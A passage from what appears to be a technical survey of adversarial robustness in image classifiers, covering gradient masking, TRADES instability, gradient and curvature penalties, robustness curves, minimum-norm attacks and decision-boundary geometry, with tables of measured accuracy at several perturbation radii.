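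Masking can also weaken attacks that do not use the network's gradients. SPSA, which estimates a direction from the network's outputs at random nearby points, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% robust accuracy. Another check uses a radius so large that the attacker can turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then be 0%, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a multi-step attack that left a small ResNet with 16% at a radius of 255/255. Accuracy above 0% in this check proves that the attack is missing errors, but an attack that reaches 0% may still miss errors close to the original image.

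ALP behaves differently from related methods that need less compute. Even when only unaltered images were trained with labels, it kept as much robustness as adversarial training on MNIST and a few points more on CIFAR-10. The MNIST difference is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test images, and combining ALP with full adversarial training did not improve robustness against the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that the remaining advantage is real, because ALP also distorts the loss surface and a stronger attack might remove it. But such an attack would have to find errors around most of the digits that withstood 10,000 restarts to reduce ALP's robustness to that of logit squeezing.

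### The loss or the training attack?

The released ImageNet model departed from adversarial training in both ways that Engstrom and colleagues name, so we can't tell from its failure which one was responsible. Mosbach and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet help to separate the two. In those experiments, every training attack pushed the image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This is a weak way to look for errors, because the nearest error usually belongs to a more plausible class.

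With this attack, the choice of loss made a large difference. At 16/255, ALP that used labels only on unaltered images fell from 17.2% accuracy under the default attack to 0.8% under the strongest. Adversarial training on the same kind of altered image fell from 25.5% to 16.3%, and adding ALP to it gave 16.5%. The classification loss at the altered image evidently added robustness that the pairing penalty did not. But the CIFAR-10 network in the table also learned its labels only from unaltered images, and with untargeted training attacks it kept 10.7% accuracy, more than adversarial training did.

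So the collapse came when training both left the label out at the altered point and used a targeted attack, and neither is enough to cause it alone. However, Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes or larger images could also have contributed. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that untargeted attacks also make ordinary adversarial training more robust, as Engstrom and colleagues had suspected.

### Why TRADES holds up

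TRADES is a good test of this explanation because it too applies the classification loss only to unaltered images and adds a penalty for disagreement between outputs. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, which the classification loss addresses, and boundary error, which the penalty addresses. Boundary error involves only examples that the model already classifies correctly, so any different prediction within the ball is wrong, and the penalty does not need the label.

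In the two-class theory, the penalty is at least 1 whenever the two predictions differ, however small the scores are. For several classes, Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the two outputs' probabilities. With two classes, this is at least 0.69 if the predictions differ. It is 0.694 for the logits that moved from (0.2, 0) to (0.09, 0.11), a flip that previously received almost no penalty.

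Many later experiments lose this property. *SORA* (2026), which still uses TRADES as a baseline, gives the penalty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the cross-entropy minus the uncertainty already present in the output for the unaltered image. For the same logits it is 0.006, or 0.036 when multiplied by the usual weight, β = 6. With two classes and a perfect search, an example with an error in its ball has a total loss of at least 0.62 at β = 6 and 0.41 at β = 1. ALP's minimum of 0.53 at λ = 0.5 lies between these values, so the form of the penalty alone can't explain why TRADES holds up and the released ALP model did not.

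The training attack is a more plausible reason that TRADES held up better than logit squeezing in re-tests. TRADES runs PGD, usually for ten steps and with no target class, to maximise the same disagreement that its loss penalises. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the image itself. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, going from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps lowered the accuracy of the β = 6 model only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%, which is still a small drop compared with that of logit squeezing.

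However, TRADES does not always prevent gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s with the KL version at 8/255 and compared their accuracy under ten-step PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. They called a run unstable if accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, with 256 images per training batch, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3, and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at the higher values.

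The table shows two CIFAR-100 runs that differ only in their random seed, both at β = 3.

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would pick the one with half the robustness. The same bias applies within a training run, because researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy.

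Li and colleagues attribute the instability to training one set of logits to match another instead of a label. In an unstable run, accuracy on the altered training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the unaltered ones, much as it does when single-step training collapses. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the batches where the instability began, while that of the classification loss stayed fairly steady. The spikes fit their explanation, as does the larger share of unstable runs at low β, where the loss penalizes errors in the ball least. But the spikes could be a symptom of the instability rather than its cause. Training the same networks with a classification loss at the same altered points would be a more direct test.

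Some runs recovered by themselves, and Li and colleagues found a way to prompt recovery. After each epoch, they measured how well the attack was converging and, if it was converging poorly, added noise to the images in the next ten batches. Average AutoAttack accuracy for the affected seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs. The masking therefore seems to be a state that TRADES can enter and leave, which makes a single published TRADES figure less informative unless it was measured with a strong attack.

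### Penalties on the gradient

A network's outputs will also agree across a small ball if they change slowly near the example. Gradient penalties aim for this without any attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained with a weighted sum of the classification loss and the size of its gradient at the unaltered image. Apart from the weights and a constant for the scaling of the pixels, it is

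L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₁

where the last term adds up the absolute gradients of all the pixel values. If the loss were a straight line across the ℓ∞ ball, this would equal the loss at the worst point exactly. Unlike an agreement penalty it depends on the label, so it is closer to adversarial training than to ALP.

The estimate can be far too low when the loss surface is curved. For the plus example at 1 on the line, with slope 100, a boundary at 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the estimate is only 0.002 because the logistic loss is so flat at the example. The loss at the worst point within ε is 40. Beyond a slope of 10, making the score steeper without moving this boundary lowers the estimate further.

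Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version of these penalties on CIFAR-10 and found 95.34% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under PGD at a radius of 0.031. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did far better with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, trained on ImageNet. The table compares its accuracy under AutoAttack with that of an adversarially trained version.

| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
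| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Standard training leaves an error within 1/255 of every image that the network classifies correctly. The gradient penalty removes most of these errors without computing the loss at an altered image, and takes about 60% of the computation of adversarial training. It is 4.5 points behind adversarial training at the benchmark radius but 0.4 points behind at 1/255, where a straight-line estimate is less prone to error. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at 1/255. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the result, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and accuracy under 100-step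 PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

The choice of activation accounts for much of the difference from earlier attempts. Training on this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, and the gradients of a ReLU network jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. With a ResNet-50, the penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy at 4/255 and ruined accuracy on unaltered images. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with smooth GeLUs, the same training gave 30.00% robust accuracy. The change improved adversarial training only from 31.60% to 32.64%.

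### Curvature and selected directions

If curvature makes the straight-line estimate inaccurate, reducing the curvature should help. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) penalised curvature directly and reported robustness comparable to that from adversarial training. Low curvature also makes attacks more reliable, because the gradient at the image is then accurate over more of the ball. But a penalty computed only at the image can still miss a sudden change further out. For the steep classifier on the line, including the curvature raises the estimated worst loss from 0.002 to 0.06, far below the actual worst loss of 40.

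More recent work adds such penalties to adversarial training instead of replacing it, with mixed results. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) penalise a combination of the output's curvature and its slope in the direction where training data become more common. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several adversarial methods, without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) to keep the comparison controlled. The penalty raised the mean of AutoAttack and SPSA accuracy by 6.32 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by half a point.

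In a separate test with TRADES, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and by 1.3 points with horizontal flips. With full augmentation, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 8.7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 12.2. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that their model of the data no longer matched the augmented images, but they did not isolate the cause. Augmentation is standard practice, so the 6.32-point gain is not yet an improvement on the methods people use.

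*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises only the few input directions to which the network responds most strongly, and recomputes them at every training step. For inputs with 784 values, it uses seven directions. Removing those seven from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, whereas removing seven random directions changed almost nothing. An epoch takes as much compute as 2.8 steps of PGD. The method is meant for perturbations of small Euclidean length. Multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better at large radii, where the directions that matter at the example are less informative about the rest of the ball.

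## Measurements from radius zero to the benchmark

Most of the attacks in the preceding sections used a single radius of 8/255 or more, so they don't show how close the errors come to the image. A robustness curve does. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined it as the robust error at every radius:

R(ε) = P(some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y)

An example starts to count as an error when ε reaches its input margin, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of the input margins. Examples that the model misclassifies without any perturbation have a margin of zero, so the curve starts at the ordinary test error. It never falls, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. With the two points at −1 and 1 and a boundary at 0.6, the margins are 1.6 and 0.4, so the curve is zero up to 0.4, one half from 0.4 to 1.6, and one beyond that.

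Each curve is measured in one norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve sideways, by an amount that depends on the classifier. Risse and colleagues give two linear classifiers whose curves cross in the ℓ2 norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm. When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, all at Euclidean distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to one at radius 1, while the ℓ∞ curve rises in steps.

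### Finding the nearest error

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Running a minimum-norm attack once on every test image and sorting the perturbation lengths gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built such an attack from the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient and takes a step inside a ball of that radius. If the step causes an error, the attack shrinks the radius towards the length of the smallest successful perturbation found so far. Otherwise it expands the ball. The adjustments get smaller during the run.

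An attack with a fixed radius has to run again for every point on the curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) save work with a binary search over the radius for each image. After a success at 8/255 the search tries 4/255, and after a failure it tries a larger radius. This assumes that an attack that fails at one radius would also fail at every smaller one. The assumption fails for networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting, because a full FGSM step often misses errors that a step one fifth as long would find. After such a miss, a binary search with FGSM would try larger radii and move away from the nearest errors.

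*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which doubles as the large-radius check for missed errors.

### How much attacks overstate margins

An attack can miss nearer errors, so measured margins are either exact or too large. A modest overstatement matters where true robust error rises steeply with radius. If it rises by 30 points between 1/255 and 2/255, overstating every margin by a fifth makes the measured error at 1.2/255 about six points too low.

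We can rarely check measured margins against the true ones, but Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, found a case where we can. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and its scores are exactly linear inside each one. This makes it easy to compute how far any input is from the edge of its region and how far it is from where the linear scores would tie. Suppose the edge is 0.3 away. If the tie is 0.2 away, it lies inside the region and the margin is exactly 0.2. If the tie would be 0.5 away, the linear formula no longer applies there, and we know only that the margin is at least 0.3.

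Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein trained a small fully connected network on photographs of traffic signs, with a penalty that enlarges both distances. This let them compute the exact Euclidean margin for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack considered state of the art at the time. It overstated the margin by at least 10% on 2,330 images, by at least 20% on 1,145, and by 235% in the worst case. Without the penalty, they could compute exact margins for only about 1% of the images. For convolutional networks they could compute almost none, so nobody has a comparable check for the networks people use in practice.

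The 0.3 in the example is a certified radius. Certificates give an upper bound on robust error at a given radius, while attacks give a lower bound. When the two bounds are close, a stronger attack could raise the measured error only slightly.

For larger networks, the next best method is to compare many attacks. Scionis and colleagues ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 30 published robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model, and kept the smallest perturbation that caused an error on each image. They scored each attack by the share of the area above the resulting accuracy curve that it recovers, so an attack that matches the whole pool scores 100%. On the 13 held-out test models, AutoAttack averages 99.2% in the ℓ∞ norm and 97.1% in the ℓ2 norm. Their largest combination of attacks averages 99.6% in both.

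AutoAttack may be slightly better than these scores suggest, because it gives no margins and its results had to be linearly interpolated between ten radii. The good attacks therefore give nearly the same results for adversarially trained models in the ℓ∞ norm. This is reassuring, though all of them could still miss the same errors.

### Small networks at five radii

Risse and colleagues measured robustness curves for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein had trained most of these networks for an earlier paper. The table shows robust error, so lower is better. The figures at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 come from PGD on the full test set. The errors on unaltered images and the ranges at 2/255 come from the earlier paper. The lower end of each range is the error that attacks found, and the upper end is the error that certificates could not rule out, both on the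 first 1,000 test images.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255, range | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 24.63% | 60% | 91.0–100% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 27.04% | 38% | 52.5–88.5% | 68% | 92% |
| Certified | 38.91% | 43% | 46.6–48.0% | 57% | 73% |
| Adversarial with margin penalty | 35.38% | 42% | 47.9–54.2% | 63% | 84% |

The certified method, from Wong and Kolter, trains on a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. The last row is adversarial training plus the penalty from Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein.

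The first two networks fail the benchmark, but at 1/255 the adversarially trained one still classifies 62% of the images correctly, which is 85% of those it gets right unaltered. It also has the lowest error at that radius. This is unsurprising, since the earlier paper compared the networks at 2/255, a quarter of the benchmark radius.

For the standard network, PGD finds an error within 8/255 of every image, but it finds none within 1/255 for 40% of the images. The ordinary ImageNet transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested had an error within 1/255 of every image it classified correctly. Both networks score zero at the benchmark radius for their dataset. The standard network is a small CIFAR-10 model that is much less accurate on unaltered images than a modern one, so its 40% shouldn't be taken as typical of standard training. Risse and colleagues ran PGD with its default settings,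 so a stronger attack might lower the figure.

At 2/255, the adversarially trained network's error is between 52.5% and 88.5%, while the certified network's is between 46.6% and 48.0%. The certificates therefore guarantee that the certified network does better on those 1,000 images under any attack at that radius. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network leads by five points, but that lead was measured only with PGD.

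Images with different labels are far enough apart to allow robustness at 8/255, as Yang and colleagues also found. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair with different labels had a largest pixel difference of 0.27, or about 69/255, so the balls around them don't overlap until the radius reaches about 34/255. (Overlap begins at half the distance between the images, although Risse and colleagues put the limit at the full distance.) For the traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, so overlap begins at about 9/255.

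### Curves that cross

At 1/255, adversarial training does best, followed by adversarial training with the margin penalty and then certified training. At 4/255 the order is reversed. This is because the adversarially trained network starts 12 points ahead of the certified one on unaltered images but loses 11 points between radius zero and 1/255, while the certified network loses four. The lead is gone before 2/255. A curve mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images at very small radii, and at larger radii it mostly reflects how far the boundary is from the examples that the model gets right.

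On unaltered images the standard network is 2.4 points better than the adversarially trained one, but at radius 1/255 it is 22 points worse. By the same reasoning, if both curves are roughly straight in between, they cross at about a tenth of 1/255, and standard training is better only below that radius.

A small version of the construction in the proof by Risse and colleagues shows how two robust-error curves can keep crossing. All minus examples lie to the left of −10 and all plus examples to the right of 10, so a boundary at −10 and a boundary at 10 both separate the classes perfectly. To the left of −10, a ninth of the data lies at distance 0.5 from that boundary, two ninths at 2.5 and two ninths at 4.5. To the right of 10, two ninths lie at distance 1.5 from the other boundary and two ninths at 3.5. At radii 1 to 5, the boundary at −10 has robust errors of 1/9, 1/9, 3/9, 3/9 and 5/9,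 while the one at 10 has 0, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so the boundary with the lower error changes at every step. Adding more groups of examples extends the pattern to any finite list of radii.

Real curves are more regular, but they still cross. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the radius moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. They observed only one ℓ∞ pair whose curves crossed beyond the benchmark radius. One crossing can't change the ranks of ten models, so most of the ImageNet changes probably happen below 4/255, where differences in ordinary accuracy affect the ranking more.

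To avoid choosing a radius, they rank models by the area under the accuracy curve, relative to the area for an imaginary model that has the largest margin any model achieved on each image. This is a sensible summary of the whole curve but a poor guide to accuracy at radii below 1/255, which contribute very little to the area because it extends to the radius at which even the imaginary model fails on every image.

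A curve can also bend near the training radius. Risse and colleagues saw this with the margin-penalty networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Both networks had a training radius of 0.1, and the slopes of their curves changed at about that radius. The curve for the CIFAR-10 network, with a training radius of 2/255, had no visible bend. Risse and colleagues suggest the bend could be a sign of overfitting to the chosen radius. That fits how these losses work, because they do little to push the boundary further once the whole ball is on the correct side. A benchmark at exactly the training radius then gives the most favorable picture of the network, which can look much worse at a slightly larger radius.

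### Larger networks and many directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured Euclidean distances for two pretrained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at the benchmark radius of 0.5. They chose 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest error, then repeatedly for the nearest error at right angles to all the directions already found, up to 50 directions.

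The table gives the network's accuracy when an attacker can use only the first direction and when an attacker can use only the tenth. The published figures are the share of the 100 images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, multiplied by its accuracy on the full test set.

| Euclidean radius | Standard, first | Standard, tenth | Adversarial, first | Adversarial, tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
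| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

The standard network resists attack on about half of the 100 images at a fifth of the benchmark radius, and on two of them at half the benchmark radius. So it is partly robust, but only over a narrow range of radii. Changing every pixel value by 1/255 already gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.22. With only 100 images, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

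The adversarially trained network is 35 points more accurate at radius 0.1, although it was trained at radius 0.5. The standard network is more accurate only up to a radius of about 0.01, if the curves are straight that close to zero. A large training radius can still reduce accuracy at small radii, as it did in Ding and colleagues' tests.

Within 0.5 of each of the 100 images, the standard network makes errors in at least ten mutually perpendicular directions, so the nearest error is not isolated. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between these. The boundary was usually only slightly further away there, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets or on sharp spikes. The evidence is good for the errors nearest to these images, but a search that starts from gradients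 would not find every spike.

The search found 50 directions for every image, each at right angles to the others, which also suggests that the boundary is curved. If the boundary between the correct class and each of the nine others were flat, an exact search would find at most nine such directions, because a tenth would run parallel to all nine surfaces and never reach them. An inexact search could explain some of the extra directions, but probably not all 41.

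Paiton and colleagues needed smooth second derivatives to measure the curvature directly, so they replaced the networks' ReLUs with a smooth activation. They computed the curvature at the boundary points for 50 images, in ten directions each. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more in the directions that the attack had found than in random ones, and more near adversarial examples than at points between two test images. Adversarial training made it flatter, especially close to the images. With standard training, a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, had about the same distances as the ResNet-50. With adversarial training its distances were larger, but the two architectures still differed much less than the two kinds of training did.

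The dataset also matters. A standard MNIST network fell to 1.77% only at a Euclidean radius of 2, eight times the radius at which the CIFAR-10 network reached 1.91%.

### How much boundary there is

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the total size of the decision boundary rather than the distance to the nearest error. They draw random points near the training images, take one small FGSM step from each, and record how often the prediction changes. The points from which it can change form a thin layer along the boundary. If the layer is thin enough, its volume is proportional to the boundary's area. The measure is therefore related to the perimeter that appears in the theory of adversarial training, but it is unweighted.

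For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the points came from boxes extending 0.05 from each image in every pixel value, and the FGSM step was 0.0025, or about 0.6/255. Burfitt and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. On all three datasets, the convolutional networks had the least boundary around the training images at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. For fully connected networks, the pattern varied by dataset and, on MNIST, also by optimiser.

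Less boundary near the data tends to go with better accuracy in suitable networks, but this is weak evidence about robustness at small radii. A random point in one of those CIFAR-10 boxes is typically about 1.6 from the image in Euclidean distance, whereas the standard ResNet-50 already fails on nearly half the images at 0.1. So the method mostly finds boundary much further from the image than the nearest errors. Its single FGSM step also misses some of the boundary, and none of the networks had adversarial training.

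(The paper converts between norms with a theorem that puts the ratio of Euclidean to ℓ∞ distance near 0.8. That can't be right, because a change is never shorter in Euclidean length than its largest entry. For a flat boundary in a random direction, the ratio in 3,072 dimensions is about 44. The mistake does no harm to the results, which only need the ratio to be roughly constant.)

### Margins follow the features

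Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, argue that the boundary is close in some directions and far away in others because a network builds a boundary only along features that help it tell the classes apart. They tested this first on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. In a deep network trained on these data, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 within the 99 noise directions, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise.

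Nobody knows all the features of real photographs, so "Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries" splits images into bands of detail, from coarse patterns (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies), and measures the margin within each band. Networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for coarse changes and large ones for fine changes. Swapping the coarse and fine content in every training image largely swapped the margins too, so the pattern comes from the data and not just from the architecture.

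On CIFAR-10, margins were about equally small in all bands. After training on images filtered to remove fine detail, the network had large margins in the fine bands, and its accuracy on the original images was only about three points lower. A network trained on the original images had 27.45% accuracy on the filtered ones. It relied on fine detail that added little to its accuracy, which left it vulnerable to small changes.

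A second artificial dataset shows that a network may learn to use a fragile feature even when a safer one is available. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, but only by a small amount. Along another, the classes alternate in stripes ten units apart, so a boundary halfway between the stripes would have a margin of 5. When the first feature was smaller than 0.2, the network used the stripes and almost ignored it. At about 0.5, the network abruptly switched to the first feature, although that left a margin roughly a tenth as large. Test accuracy was 100% throughout. This suggests that the easiest useful feature determines where the nearest boundary lies, and that a margin of less than 1/255 requires only that the network use a feature about that small.

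Margins can also change quickly during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR-10 network for a few more epochs on images without fine detail, which removed most of its sensitivity to fine changes. They also replaced just 100 training images with their nearest adversarial examples and continued training. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary around those 100 images moved much farther away along the direction of the old attack. It changed much less around 1,000 other images.

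A boundary very close to the data therefore need not be hard to move, but moving it near some images may do little for robustness at small radii around the others. Full adversarial training has broader effects. On CIFAR-10, its training perturbations were almost all coarse, yet the margins grew most for fine changes, which suggests that the network had stopped using some features altogether.

### What a benchmark failure predicts

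There is reason to expect a model that fails at the benchmark radius to fail at smaller radii too. Nothing in the standard training loss keeps the decision boundary away from the data, and measured accuracy falls steeply from radius zero. The standard ResNet-50 had lost almost all its accuracy by half the benchmark radius, and the ImageNet transformer had lost all of its accuracy by a quarter.

Networks with similar scores at the benchmark radius can differ much more at smaller radii, which is a reason not to judge them by the benchmark alone. The small adversarially trained network is eight points better than the standard one at 8/255, but 22 points better at 1/255. Rejecting both because they fail at the benchmark would discard the network that performs best in the comparison at 1/255.

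The simplest way to predict accuracy at smaller radii from a benchmark score is to draw a straight line from accuracy on unaltered images to accuracy at the benchmark radius. The table compares this prediction with the measurements. The two transformers are those of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

| Network | Small radius | Benchmark radius | Straight line | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
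| Small CIFAR-10, standard | 1/255 | 8/255 | 66% | 40% |
| Small CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1/255 | 8/255 | 65% | 62% |
| Small CIFAR-10, certified | 1/255 | 8/255 | 57% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, standard | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 76% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, adversarial | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86% | 86% |
| ImageNet transformer, standard | 1/255 | 4/255 | 63% | 0% |
| ImageNet transformer, adversarial | 1/255 | 4/255 | 72% | 72% |

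The line is within about three points of the measured accuracy for networks whose training covered a ball, but it overestimates the accuracy of standard networks by 25 to 63 points. Part of the reason is that a score of 0% doesn't show the radius at which accuracy first reached zero. The line is also less accurate at larger radii. For the small adversarially trained network, it predicts 40% at 4/255, but the measured figure is 32%.

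I would not rely on this rule for methods whose training tolerates nearby errors, such as CCAT, or for networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting. The curves here include neither. You also can't get a score for robustness with rejection from this kind of curve, because the half-radius guarantee applies to a different classifier.

The way to determine a particular model's robustness at a small radius is to attack it at that radius. For ordinary 8-bit images, 1/255 is the natural starting point. The test should combine several minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack at 1/255 and 2/255, include runs aimed at each likely wrong class, and record the smallest perturbation found that causes an error on each image. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about ±3 percentage points. The attacks should also drive accuracy to zero at large radii, and adding steps or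 restarts should no longer change the result.

Attacks can prove that a network is not robust, but proving that it is robust takes certificates, which are still hard to get for ordinary networks. On the small standard CIFAR-10 network, 9% of the images were still correctly classified after attacks at 2/255, and the verifiers used by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein could not certify any of them.
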